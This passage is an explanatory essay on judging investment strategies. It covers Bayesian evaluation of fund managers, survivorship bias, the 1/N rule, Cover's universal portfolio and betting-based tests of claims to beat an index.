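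Renaissance has kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because its patterns can earn only so much money and larger orders would move the prices it was trying to exploit. A strategy with these limits can't make everyone rich, even if everyone knows about it.

Outsiders could still buy Renaissance's other funds, which trade more slowly and can hold far more money. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the firm's largest fund for outsiders lost about a fifth of its value and the S&P 500 rose 18%. An investor who had correctly identified Renaissance as the most successful trading firm in the world, and bought its largest fund open to her, would have done much worse than the index that year.

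## What should an investor do who cannot tell which strategy will win?

An investor who can't tell from past records which strategy will win still has to put her money somewhere. A statistical test can only show whether luck could explain a fund's record. Her decision also depends on how much she would gain if the fund were good and how much she would lose if it weren't. So a lack of proof that a fund has an edge isn't enough reason to act as if it has none, although many people argue that it is.

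### When a good bet fails the test

Suppose a fund has beaten its benchmark by 2% a year after costs for ten years, with a tracking error of 5%. Its t-statistic is about 1.3, too low to reject the null hypothesis that its true edge is zero. Suppose also that an investor believes one in ten such funds has a true edge of 3% a year after costs, and the other nine trail their benchmark by 1% a year because of fees. Before she sees the record, she expects the fund's edge to be 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6% a year, so she should avoid it.

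A ten-year lead of 2% is about five times as likely for a fund with an edge of 3% as for one with an edge of −1%. The record multiplies the odds that the fund is good by five, which raises the probability from 10% to about 35.5%. The expected edge becomes 0.355 × 3 − 0.645 × 1, or about 0.4%. Because this is positive, she should put some money in the fund, although it is still more likely to be bad than good.

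If she had started by believing that only one fund in fifty is good, the same record would raise the probability that this fund is good to about 9%, and her expected edge would be −0.6%. She would break even if she had started by believing that about one fund in sixteen is good. The t-statistic is 1.3 whatever an investor believed at the start, so it can't be used to decide which investors should buy.

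A fund that passes the test can still be a bad purchase. Suppose a bond fund has a long record and a tiny tracking error, so its edge of 0.05% a year is almost certainly real. On $10,000, that edge is worth $5 a year. An investor who would owe $1,200 in tax for moving that money into the fund should stay where she is.

### How sceptical does an investor have to be?

In *Should Investors Avoid All Actively Managed Mutual Funds?* (2001), Klaas Baks, Andrew Metrick and Jessica Wachter worked out what an investor would have to believe about fund managers to avoid all of them. In their model, the investor divides her money among a safe asset, index funds and one active manager. The manager's return has three parts: his edge, the return of a mixture of index funds that moves as his fund does, and luck. She likes a high average return and dislikes variance. Under these assumptions, she should invest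 with him if, given his record and her earlier beliefs, she expects his edge to be above zero. The larger the edge she expects and the less his results vary by luck, the more she should invest.

Two extreme beliefs make the investor's decision simple. If she finds every possible edge equally plausible in advance, her best estimate of a manager's edge is his past lead, so she would invest with anyone whose past lead is positive. In the data Baks and colleagues used, that meant 705 of 1,437 managers. If she is certain that no manager has skill, no record can change her mind and she never invests with one. They were more interested in the beliefs between these extremes.

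#### The prior

*Bayesian Performance Evaluation* (Baks, Metrick and Wachter, 1999), an earlier version of the work, compares managers with students taking a multiple-choice test that offers four answers to each question. A student who knows nothing should expect to score 25%, so nobody's expected score is lower than that, even if some students have scored less. If the test is very hard and a student has averaged over 50%, she has probably been lucky as well as clever.

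Before seeing any returns, the investor in Baks and colleagues' model gives each manager a probability q of being skilled. An unskilled manager has a negative edge, equal in size to the sum of his fees, his trading costs and a small amount he loses by trading with skilled managers. A skilled manager's edge is above that floor and follows the right-hand half of a bell curve, so edges just above the floor are the most common. Baks and colleagues also required the average edge before fees and costs to be zero, in keeping with Sharpe's arithmetic, so their investor expects the average fund to trail the index funds by its full costs.

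She can set up these beliefs by asking how likely the manager is to have any skill, how likely his edge is to exceed 0.25% a month, what fees he charges and how much he spends on trading. She then updates her beliefs.

1. She multiplies the odds that he is skilled by the number of times more probable his record is if he is skilled than if he isn't.
2. She estimates what his edge would be if he were skilled. This is roughly a weighted average of his past lead and the floor, and a longer record gets more weight.
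3. She multiplies that estimate by the new probability that he is skilled, multiplies the floor by the probability that he isn't, and adds the two.

#### A long record and a brilliant one

Baks and colleagues applied this to 1,437 American stock funds that existed at the end of 1996. They used only the returns earned under each fund's current manager, which covered 51 months on average. The benchmark was Carhart's mix of portfolios without the momentum portfolio.

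Robert Sanborn of the Oakmark Fund had the most striking record by the usual test, with a t-statistic of 3.8. He had beaten the benchmark by 0.92% a month over 64 months. If all 1,437 managers had an edge of exactly zero, the best of them would still do that well about 18% of the time, so his record doesn't rule out the possibility that nobody had an edge.

Charles Albers had run the Guardian Park Avenue fund since July 1972 and had beaten the benchmark by 0.24% a month after fees, or about 2.9% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.8. Among 1,437 managers who had no edge after fees, about four would be expected to do as well by luck. But an unskilled manager with Albers's fees and trading costs should trail the benchmark by about 0.13% a month, and Albers's record is 4.3 standard errors above that. The chance that even one of 1,437 such managers would do so well by luck is less than 2%. The Bayesian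 calculation and the usual test disagree partly because they use different figures for what an unskilled manager would earn.

An investor who believes that one manager in 100 has skill, and that one in 1,000 has an edge above 0.25% a month before fees, should expect Albers to have an edge of about 0.13% a month after fees. Albers's expected edge after fees stays positive until the investor lowers the one-in-1,000 estimate to about 6 in 100,000.

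For very sceptical investors, Albers's record is better evidence of skill than Sanborn's. They think an edge of 0.92% a month is almost impossible, so they must attribute most of Sanborn's lead to luck, whether or not he has skill. They find an edge of 0.24% a month rare but believable, and Albers's 24 years of results fit it well. In the 1999 calculations, Sanborn's Oakmark fund was never among the ten most attractive funds for investors who thought that at most one manager in 100 had an edge above 0.25% a month.

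#### How much she should invest

Below are the results for an investor who believes that one manager in 100 has some skill.

| Managers she believes have an edge above 0.25% a month | Share of her wealth with the best manager | Cost of avoiding all active managers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 in 100,000 | 0% | none |
| 5 in 10,000 | 175% | 0.08% a month |
| 10 in 10,000 | 249% | 0.16% a month |

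The cost is the certain return that would compensate an investor for not being able to invest with the managers. It is about 1% a year in the second row and 1.9% in the third.

More generally, an investor should invest with at least one manager if she believes that more than two in 10,000 have some skill and more than one in 10,000 have an edge above 0.25% a month. The 1999 version put the threshold lower, at one manager in 100,000. No study of fund returns could distinguish such beliefs from the belief that nobody has skill.

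The holdings are larger than her wealth because the model allows her to borrow and sell short as much as she likes, without taxes or sales charges. In the third row she also bets against the market with 66% of her wealth. Most savers can't do any of this, but by the model's formula, an investor with the beliefs in the third row would still gain roughly 0.7% a year if she put only half her wealth with the manager and adjusted her other holdings to suit.

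Baks and colleagues stress that the possible outcomes are lopsided. If the manager has no skill, the investor loses the manager's fees and costs, whereas a skilled manager could earn her several times that amount. They describe a common argument in three steps: assume that no manager has skill, find that the data don't reject this, and therefore avoid them all. They conclude that "step 2 does not imply step 3". But they don't tell everyone to buy active funds, and they say that most investors may do best with simple rules of thumb.

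Following the study's method would have been awkward. Knowledge at Wharton's *The 6% Factor* lists the five managers or teams the study picked out, whose past leads ranged from 2.9% to 4.1% a year. Most had left their funds by the time of that article. One of them, Albers, had moved to another fund, so an investor who had correctly chosen him would have had to follow him there.

### Objections to the calculation

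All 1,437 funds had survived to the end of 1996, and funds with bad records are more likely to close. Baks and colleagues argued that this does not matter to an investor who judges one manager at a time. Survival depends on past returns, which she can already see, so she learns nothing more from knowing that the fund survived.

This only works if her beliefs about different managers are unrelated. *Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh 2011) shows why with an example of two funds. Each fund's annual return has a standard deviation of 15%, and after ten years only the fund with the higher return survives, having averaged 5% a year. If the two funds' expected returns are unrelated, 5% is also the best estimate of the survivor's expected return. But if both funds have the same expected return, the survivor was the luckier of the two, and the best estimate is 2.7 points lower. Most people's beliefs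 are somewhere between these cases, so Stambaugh concluded that the usual correction for survivorship, which treats all funds as equally good, generally subtracts too much.

The same assumption causes trouble when an investor looks at many funds. Jones and Shanken proved in *Mutual Fund Performance with Learning Across Funds* (2005) that if she judges each fund separately, the highest expected edge grows without limit as she adds funds to her list, even if no manager has any skill. In the earlier example, the best of 1,000 strategies without skill led by about 7.2 points a year over five years. If she assumes that each strategy's true edge comes from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of two points, she should expect four ninths of any past lead to continue, which gives the winner an expected edge of 3.2 points a year. With a million such strategies, the winner's expected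 edge would be 4.8 points.

She could avoid this mistake by looking at all the records together, as Chen and Dim did with trading strategies. The 1,000 leads vary only as much as luck would make them, so she should conclude that there is little skill to find. Jones and Shanken therefore move each fund's estimate towards the average of the group. *Cross-sectional learning and short-run persistence* (Huij and Verbeek, 2007) takes a similar approach, so that investors don't have to state any beliefs about skill.

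Moving every estimate of skill towards one average can hide an exceptional manager. *Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of How Skill Is Distributed* (2019) describes a method that sorts funds into groups by their returns alone and moves each estimate towards its group's average. A very good fund can form a group by itself.

The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too, since a benchmark that leaves something out can make an unskilled manager look skilled. Baks and colleagues got similar results with two other benchmarks. *Evaluating and Investing in Equity Mutual Funds* (Pastor and Stambaugh, 2000) lets the investor state separately how much she doubts the benchmark and how much she believes in skill. Under this method, an investor who is sure that no manager has skill may still have a reason to hold active funds, because they may give her a mixture of shares that the available index funds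 can't.

The calculation also assumes that a manager's edge never changes, and it uses no data from after 1996. Barras and colleagues estimated that the proportion of skilled funds fell from 14.4% in 1990 to 0.6% in 2006. In the ten-year example, the investor should buy if she starts from 14.4% but not if she starts from 0.6%. The lower figure may be too low, since their method can miss small edges, but an investor who learns from all funds should still be more sceptical now than in 1996. She should also expect less from managers who rely on published signals, because the returns to those signals have fallen.

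### Choosing without probabilities

For investors who don't trust any prior, even a sceptical one, decision theorists have proposed rules that use only the possible outcomes. In the earlier market with a boom and a slump, cash returned 2% in both, the index fund gained 12% in the boom and lost 8% in the slump, and the technology stock gained 30% in the boom and lost 45% in the slump.

An investor who follows the maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst case. Here that is cash, even if a boom is 99% likely. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version in 1989, in which she considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. If she is sure that the chance of a boom is between 55% and 65%, she uses 55% for the index fund. Its expected return is then 3%, so she prefers it to cash if she cares only about expected returns.

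The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. An investor's regret is how far she ends up behind the option that turned out best, and the rule is to make her largest possible regret as small as she can. If she can hold only cash and the index fund, she should put half her money in each under this rule.

| Holding | Regret in a boom | Regret in a slump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
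| Cash | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Index fund | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| Half in each | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |

The result depends on which other investments are available. If she can also buy the technology stock, which rises 30% in a boom, missing a boom causes her much more regret. Under the rule, she now puts about 85% in the index fund, 15% in the technology stock and nothing in cash, even though the stock has a negative edge. Her largest regret is then 15.4 points.

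Neither rule is much help in choosing a manager, because in their simplest form both ignore his record. Suppose his edge is either 3% or −1%. A maximin investor, like the dogmatic one, never hires him, while a minimax-regret investor gives him 75% of her money.

### Splitting the money equally

Under minimax regret, an investor who knows nothing that distinguishes one investment from another puts the same amount in each. Many people do this without any theory, and researchers call it the 1/N rule. Until 2009 most finance professors would have expected it to do worse than a portfolio calculated from past returns.

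*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models that used past returns to choose a portfolio. It tested the portfolios on later returns in seven sets of data. None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split.

A calculated portfolio of 25 investments needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations, all of which the investor must estimate. The calculation puts the most money into whatever looks best in the data, which is often whatever has been luckiest. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give a formula for how much this costs. If there are N investments, T months of data and a best possible Sharpe ratio of S a month, the calculated portfolio reaches approximately the following fraction of S:

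√[(1 − N/T) ÷ (1 + N/(T × S²))].

Suppose the best possible Sharpe ratio is 0.5 a year, or 0.144 a month, close to that of the S&P 500. With 25 investments and ten years of data, the calculated portfolio reaches about 27% of that ratio. With 50 years of data, it reaches about 57%. If the equal split reaches 85%, the calculated portfolio needs more than 3,200 months of data, or over 266 years, to overtake it.

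This agrees with an estimate by DeMiguel and colleagues of about 3,000 months of data for 25 investments and 6,000 for 50. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the second figure famous as 500 years. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* quotes his version, in which investors can switch to the complicated method in the year 2500, and finds that the research behind it is less clear-cut. The 500-year figure comes from a simulation and depends heavily on how good the equal split is. If the equal split reaches only half of the best possible Sharpe ratio, the formula gives 36 years for 25 investments instead of about 270.

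Two theoretical results suggest why the equal split might do well. Yuan and Zhou prove that it is the best portfolio of a very large number of investments if a single common influence drives all their returns and the rest of their movements cancel out. They also cite a 2012 proof by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal that it is nearly optimal when an investor is very unsure which probabilities are right. So caution about probabilities, which led the investor to hold cash in the boom-and-slump market, can lead her to split her money equally among risky investments if she has already decided to hold some.

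#### Can anything beat it?

According to *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025), Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek challenged the result in 2012. They pointed out that the calculated portfolios had been set a much higher target return than the equal split. When the target was the same, the calculated portfolio beat the equal split on most of the same data. They also proposed two rules, one using only estimates of how much each investment's returns vary and the other using only estimates of its return relative to its risk. Both beat the equal split even after trading costs.

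Other researchers have since proposed many more rules. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 whose inventors had said they would win. All 13 beat the equal split on a standard set of 25 American share portfolios, but the result reversed when Li repeated the comparison on 6,000 sampled datasets. The inventors may have picked datasets that favoured their rules, much as investors pick funds that have done well.

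Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the 2009 study on six datasets, with data up to 2023. The same rules had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than the equal split in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with 5 cases in the original study. At the 10% threshold used, luck alone would produce about seven. But no rule won on every dataset. The simplest calculated portfolio did worst where it traded most. On data for American industries, it traded on average 154 times its value every month, while the equal split traded about 2% of its value.

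The whole-market portfolio, which an index fund holds, was one of the rules they tested. It did better than the equal split when the choices were the sectors of the S&P 500, but worse when they were ten American industries. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) suggests that the equal split is hardest to beat over short periods, when estimates are least reliable, and that calculated portfolios become more competitive over longer ones.

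An investor who splits her money equally among funds still has to choose which funds to include. If her pension plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund, an equal split puts 90% of her money in shares. If it offers one share fund and nine bond funds, only 10% goes into shares. That difference will probably affect her results more than any choice among the share funds.

### Backing several strategies at once

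An investor can also split her money among strategies and then leave it alone. If she puts half in each of two strategies, the better one starts with half her money, so she ends with at least half of what she would have had by putting everything in it. This holds whatever happens, provided neither strategy can lose more than she put in. If she splits her money equally among N strategies, she ends with at least 1/N of what she would have had with the best one alone.

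An investor who splits her money equally between two strategies and never rebalances ends up with half of what the better one alone would have given her only if the other loses everything. Over 30 years, ending up with half as much is equivalent to growing about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly, because (log 2)/30 = 0.023. If one strategy earns 10% a year and the other 6%, $100 split equally between them grows to about $1,160 over the same period, a return of 8.5% a year.

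The guarantee weakens as she adds strategies. With ten, her growth rate could be up to 7.7 percentage points a year below the best strategy's, and with 1,000 it could be up to 23 points below. If the best of the 1,000 grows at 15% a year, she knows only that her money won't shrink by more than about 8% a year, which is a worse guarantee than a savings account offers.

She can also split the money unequally. Suppose she puts 90% in an index fund and 1% in each of ten other strategies. She can't end with less than 90% of what she would have had from the index fund alone, so over 30 years she gives up at most 0.35 percentage points of growth a year. If the index fund earns 8% a year and one of the ten strategies earns 20%, she ends about 14% richer than if she had bought only the index fund, even if the other nine lose everything. However, earning 20% a year for 30 years is extremely rare.

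These starting shares serve as a prior. If she wouldn't trust a strategy with 1% of her money, she should leave it out, but she then has no guarantee about how far she could fall behind it. Over time, the strategies that do better than the rest make up more of her wealth without any decision from her, much as evidence raises the probability of a belief.

### Cover's universal portfolio

In 1991, Thomas Cover extended this idea to an infinite number of strategies by considering every fixed mix of a given set of investments. An investor with a fixed mix trades at the end of every period to return each investment to its set percentage of the portfolio.

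As with companies A and B earlier, rebalancing can make a fixed mix better than any of the investments in it. Suppose a share alternately doubles one year and halves the next, while cash earns nothing. After 20 years, $100 in either is still $100. But an investor who rebalances to half shares and half cash every year gains 12.5% every two years and ends with about $325. No other fixed mix does better, though nobody could have known in advance that half and half would be best.

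Cover's universal portfolio works as follows.

1. Imagine that the investor divides her money evenly among all the fixed mixes, from 0% in the share to 100%.
2. Each small part follows its own mix and keeps whatever it earns.
3. In practice she adds up all the parts and makes one set of trades for the total. What she holds is an average of all the mixes, in which the ones that have done well so far count for more.

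In this example she ends with about $234, which is less than the $325 from the best mix but more than twice what she would have had from holding either the share or cash alone.

Dividing the money among infinitely many strategies gives the investor a guarantee, even though each one starts with almost none of it, because mixes that are close together have similar results. If 50% turns out to be the best share to hold in one investment, 49% and 51% do almost as well, so a reasonable part of her money is always near the best mix. Cover proved, without assuming anything about probabilities, that with two investments and n periods she ends with at least 1/(n + 1) of the best mix's wealth, whatever prices do. The best mix may end with far more money, but if she trades once a year, its yearly growth can exceed hers by at most log(n + 1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the years go by.

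It shrinks too slowly to be of much use to a saver. These are the guarantees after 30 years:

| Investments | How often she trades | Least she can have, compared with the best fixed mix | Greatest shortfall in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Once a year | 1/31 | 11 points |
| 2 | Once a month | 1/361 | 20 points |
| 10 | Once a year | 1/212,000,000 | 64 points |

With two investments and yearly trading, the greatest possible shortfall takes about 650 years to fall to one point a year. Cover and Erik Ordentlich later improved the guarantee by starting with more money in the extreme mixes. This lowers the first figure in the last column to about 8 points a year, which is still more than shares usually earn.

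Like Fernholz's guarantees, these describe the worst case, and actual results can be much better. Cover tested the method on 22 years of daily prices for two companies, Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, whose shares had risen about ninefold and fourfold. The best fixed mix would have multiplied an investor's money by about 74, and the universal portfolio by about 39. That is more than half of the best mix's wealth, compared with a guaranteed 1/5,652. But he had chosen the two shares because their prices varied so much, which is when rebalancing gains the most, and he left out the cost of daily trading.

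## How should a claim that one strategy beats all others be judged?

Cover's guarantee applies to the universal portfolio's final wealth compared with that of every fixed mix of the same investments, before trading costs. People who claim that one strategy beats another are rarely so exact, and whether they are right often depends on the details they leave out.

Nobody can test such a claim until the person who makes it has specified:

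- the strategy, as a rule that somebody else could follow
- the rivals it is supposed to beat
- the measure, such as average return, long-run growth, or return after allowing for risk
- the costs and taxes
- the horizon
- the investors it is for

Suppose an adviser claims that a certain small-company fund beats an index fund of the whole market. After yearly fees, the small-company fund grows by 8.5% a year and the index fund by 8%, but the small-company fund charges a 3% entry fee. The adviser is right for $10,000 held for 30 years in a tax-free account. Each later row of the table changes one of these conditions.

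| What changes | Small-company fund | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $112,100 | $100,600 |
| The horizon is 5 years | $14,590 | $14,690 |
| The investor pays 15% tax on gains, every year in the small-company fund but only at the end in the index fund | $78,600 | $87,000 |
| The rival is an index fund of small companies that grows by 9% and has no entry charge | $112,100 | $132,700 |
| The measure is average yearly return, compared with an index position that swings as widely | 10.5% | 11.5% |

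The last row assumes that the small-company fund swings by 20% a year and the index by 15%, and that investors can borrow at 2%. The claim may also be true for a saver with $10,000 but false for a pension fund with $50 billion, whose buying would push up small companies' share prices. So the adviser and a critic could disagree even though each was right about the case they had in mind.

### Who has to prove what

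Even a precise claim, such as "Something will beat the index," can be impossible to refute. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) gives an extreme version. For any sequence of price rises and falls that a computer program can generate, some trader bets all her money on the correct move every time, doubling it with each bet. After ten moves, she has turned $1 into $1,024. But there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, and a different trader wins on each. If each of these traders starts with $1, their combined wealth is still $1,024 after ten moves, but one trader has all of it, and nobody could have picked her out in advance.

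"Nothing beats the index" is a much riskier claim, because a single strategy can refute it if someone names that strategy beforehand and it wins by more than luck would explain. Failed attempts support the claim only gradually. Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that no published rule has an edge or that one in 50 has an edge of 2% a year, with the usual tracking error of 5%. Researchers then test 100 of the rules on ten years of new results. A rule with that edge passes the usual test only 24% of the time, and a rule with no edge passes 2.5% of the time. If all 100 rules fail, her probability that none has an edge rises from 50% to only about 61%. The tests also leave out every rule that its owner keeps secret.

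Anyone who claims that a strategy beats the index should have to supply the evidence, since most strategies don't beat it. He also has to fix the strategy before seeing the test data, and he shouldn't use the results to decide when to stop. If he checks a worthless strategy once a year for 20 years and stops as soon as its t-statistic passes 1.96, he has about a one in eight chance of declaring success, instead of one in 40 with a single check. This habit is common outside finance too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

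### The efficient index hypothesis

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and the statistician Glenn Shafer have developed a version of "nothing beats the index" that a test could refute. Vovk (2011), in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model as a corollary of the Black–Scholes model*, calls it the efficient index hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we should not expect a trading strategy to multiply its starting money by a much larger factor than the index does, provided the strategy is named in advance and can never lose more than that money.

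The limit on losses rules out the trick of doubling a bet after every loss. A gambler who does this will nearly always end the evening slightly ahead, but only because she is prepared to lose an enormous sum on a bad night. If her losses can't exceed her stake, she will sometimes lose all of it, and those losses offset her many small wins.

The hypothesis concerns one index, so a defender can't switch to another when the evidence goes against it. It also avoids the joint-hypothesis problem, because testing it requires no model of how much return investors should expect for a given risk. Shafer (2018), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, applies the same idea to a speculator who trades at the market's prices, without assuming that they follow any probability distribution. *New procedures for testing whether stock price processes are martingales*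 (2009) describes how an investor could disprove market efficiency by multiplying her capital many times.

Vovk and Shafer (2016), in *A probability-free and continuous-time explanation of the equity premium and CAPM*, see a lot of empirical support for the hypothesis when the index is cheap to trade, like the S&P 500. They don't assert it for cash. In their model, where cash earns no interest, the hypothesis implies that the index will eventually beat cash by any given factor.

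However, the hypothesis is much weaker than "nothing beats the index". It is compatible with a strategy that grows 2% a year faster than the index, which would leave a saver with about 2.2 times as much money after 40 years. So evidence for the hypothesis doesn't show that a saver has no better option than the index.

### How much a lead is worth as evidence

The evidence against the hypothesis is measured by the strategy's relative wealth, which is the factor by which the strategy has multiplied its money divided by the factor for the index. If the strategy has tripled its money while the index has doubled, its relative wealth is 1.5. *Game-Theoretic Capital Asset Pricing in Continuous Time* (Vovk and Shafer, 2001) connects this measure to ordinary statistical tests, with a test at the 5% level corresponding to a relative wealth of 1/0.05, or 20.

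The connection comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. It can be proved here in four steps.

1. Suppose that the index is the growth-optimal portfolio. Then the relative wealth of any other strategy averages at most 1 on every future date, as it did for the Kelly gambler's rivals.
2. Take any strategy, and suppose that the investor moves all her money into the index as soon as her relative wealth reaches 20. This is also a strategy, so its relative wealth averages at most 1 too.
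3. Whenever she reaches 20, she stays there, because from then on she holds the index.
4. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would therefore be above 1. So her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

She can check her relative wealth every day and stop whenever she likes, and the 5% still holds. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to stop depends on the data.

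As the first step shows, a relative wealth of 20 would refute the claim that the index is growth-optimal. An investor could reach 20 without any edge, by borrowing to buy more of the index. In the boom-and-slump market, the growth-optimal portfolio puts 204% of her wealth into the index fund, and it would typically reach a relative wealth of 20 after about 570 years. A test for an edge therefore has to remove the effect of such borrowing. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) does this by subtracting the part of a fund's return that moves with the market and compounding the rest.

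A drawback of this adjustment is that they use the fund's whole record to estimate how closely it follows the market. A manager who follows the market closely in some periods and not in others can therefore produce a high value along the way that disappears by the end. Their earlier paper, *A Martingale Test for Alpha*, used the highest value reached, but the later one uses only the final value.

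#### A very slow test

If a strategy's wealth grows 2% a year faster than the index, its relative wealth takes about 150 years to reach 20, because most of its return matches the index's. The tester can shorten the wait by betting on the difference between the two. For every dollar of her stake, she might buy $8 of the strategy and sell $7 of the index short, which is the growth-optimal size for an edge of 2% and a tracking error of 5%.

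| Yearly lead over the index | Years to reach 20, holding the strategy | Years to reach 20, with the best-sized bet | Years to an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 301 | 150 | 100 |
| 2% | 151 | 37 | 25 |
| 4% | 76 | 9 | 6 |

Even the best-sized bet takes about 50% longer than the t-statistic, partly because the tester is free to stop at any time. She also has to guess the size of the edge. If she bets $8 per dollar and the true edge is 1%, her stake doesn't grow over the long run, as happened to the coin gambler who staked twice what Kelly's rule recommends. Foster and colleagues therefore spread the stake over bets of several sizes. They also consider options that limit the loss in any one month, so that an enlarged bet can't lose more than its stake.

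An extreme result can be weak evidence for a modest claim. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) gives a numerical example that applies well to investing. Suppose a manager claims an edge of one percentage point a year with a tracking error of 10 points, and then beats the index by 30 points in a single year. The p-value is about 0.001, which looks convincing. But the result is only 1.34 times as likely if the edge is one point as if it is zero, so a bet designed to detect a one-point edge would have turned $1 into $1.34.

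### Dividing the stake among many attempts

The betting method has a simple way to account for a search through many strategies. The same paper gives the example of a scientist who tests 20 chemicals and finds that only the last has an effect, at the 5% level. If she bet $1 on each test, she would lose the first 19 bets and collect $20 on the last. She would end with the same $20 she spent, a factor of 1, which is no evidence of an effect.

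Investment strategies seldom lose everything, so the result is usually better for the investor. If she divides $20 equally among 20 strategies, and one reaches a relative wealth of 20 while the others match the index, she has the equivalent of $39, a factor of 1.95. She can also divide the money unequally. If she puts half of it on the strategy she believes in most, a factor of 40 on that strategy is enough to give her a factor of 20 overall. Ramdas and colleagues stress that she has to choose these shares before she sees the data.

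Foster and colleagues applied their test to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, and got a p-value of about 0.00095, which corresponds to a stake that has grown about 1,050-fold. They pointed out that Berkshire had attracted attention because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the p-value rises to 0.475, which corresponds to a factor of about 2. The same prices are therefore almost no evidence of a good choice for somebody who noticed Berkshire at the end of the period, though they are strong evidence for somebody who named it at the start.

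### When the listener can't check

An adviser usually knows more than the investor about how many strategies he tried and how he chose the record he presents. He may even have manufactured that record. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a manager with no skill can imitate any winning record without knowing how the winner achieved it.

Suppose a fund manager wants to beat her benchmark by exactly 4% every year. Each year she sells options that pay out only if the market falls below a certain level, which she chooses so that the chance of a payout is at most 3.8%. If the market stays above that level, the buyers' payments put her 4% ahead. If it doesn't, the fund loses everything. She has at least a 68% chance of lasting ten years, and a t-test would then treat her ten straight successes as strong evidence of skill. But her wealth relative to the benchmark would be only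 1.04¹⁰, or 1.48, and Ville's theorem puts the chance of reaching 1.48 by luck at up to 68%, so by this measure her record is only weak evidence of skill.

*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) also shows that delaying managers' bonuses, making them invest their own money or penalising them for losses is not enough to drive out the unskilled. Such reforms won't stop the manipulation unless managers also reveal their holdings and strategies.

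#### Refusing all advice

Some people respond by ignoring investment advice altogether. In an online discussion of market efficiency, one participant described an "iron law" of doing this, with an exception for index funds. The participant imagined an adviser who offers good arguments, real profits and statistics that make luck unlikely. When the listener asks whether the market has since caught up, the adviser says he has kept the method secret until now. The listener can't tell whether he is lying or confused. The participant therefore wanted to know why good strategies might exist at all before considering any in particular. The other person in the exchange thought it more useful to name some, and recommended a finance textbook on why index funds needn't be the whole answer even in an efficient market.

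Refusing to act on such a claim is reasonable when many advisers sound equally convincing. If 20 of them recommend different strategies and only one is right, a listener who can't tell them apart has a 5% chance of choosing correctly. If the right strategy adds three percentage points a year and the others add nothing, following an adviser at random adds 0.15 points a year on average, which a modest fee would wipe out.

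On another forum, an investor had recommended funds of cheap and steady shares. One reader guessed that the advice had a one in three chance of adding three points a year and would otherwise match the market. On $100,000, that is worth $1,000 a year, less about $100 for the extra trouble. Someone else thought that one in three might be too high by orders of magnitude. The advice breaks even at one in 30, so whether to follow it depends on whose estimate of the probability is better. The investor agreed that most people could rationally ignore the advice, since other, somewhat conflicting advice sounded equally plausible. Investing had been his main source of income for 20 years, and he may well have been right about the funds, but he had no easy way to prove his ability in a blog post.

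A rule against all advice also excludes advice that requires no trust. One contributor to the same discussion urged charities to move idle cash into safe accounts that paid about 2.5 percentage points more. On $15 million, the difference comes to more than $1 million over three years. A charity can check this by comparing two interest rates, without considering the adviser's record.

#### What would count as proof

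When share prices crashed in early 2020, some members of a forum had already sold their shares or bought options that paid out in a crash. This started a long argument about whether they had beaten the market or been lucky. One writer proposed that either great wealth or a complete record of real trades, compared with a benchmark that allows for risk, would be convincing evidence.

An investor's wealth is weak evidence that their strategy beats all others, partly because it can come from luck. About one person in 32,800 will call 15 coin tosses in a row correctly, so if every American tried, some 10,000 would succeed and look like geniuses. If they had bet everything on each toss, all of them would be very rich. Great wealth may also come from a large starting sum, and somebody with a small edge and small savings won't be rich for a long time.

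Critics objected that a complete record would miss people who are right only occasionally. One said that a major opportunity came along about every five years, and that he had been right each time, though his other trades had done much worse. The writer replied that such successes would still compound into an impressive record. They would, but if each opportunity doubled his money relative to the index, he would need five in a row, or 25 years, to pass a factor of 20. He would also have to identify those trades in writing beforehand. Another critic imagined a market that is wrong only once in 50 years, just before a crash that clever people can foresee. No investor would live long enough to prove that she was one of them. The standard of proof is therefore too strict to recognise everyone with an edge, but a listener who relaxes it will mostly believe people who have been lucky.

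### Three claims put to the test

Someone who claims that "nothing beats an index fund" first has to say which index, over what period and for whom. If the claim covers every strategy, the Medallion fund is strong evidence against it. Somebody could have stated the rule "give the money to Medallion" in 1988. By 2018, Medallion's reported returns before fees would have produced about 200,000 times as much wealth as the S&P 500, which itself grew roughly twentyfold. Foster and Young put the number of hedge funds at nearly 10,000. An investor who had divided her money equally among 10,000 funds, including Medallion, would still have ended with about 20 times as much as the index gave, even if all the other funds had lost everything.

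The sum is hypothetical, because the fund paid out its profits and stayed small. If the claim covers only strategies that ordinary savers can name and buy today, Medallion doesn't refute it, because the fund is closed to them. That narrower claim has held up in many tests, though it is easier to defend for large American companies than for bonds.

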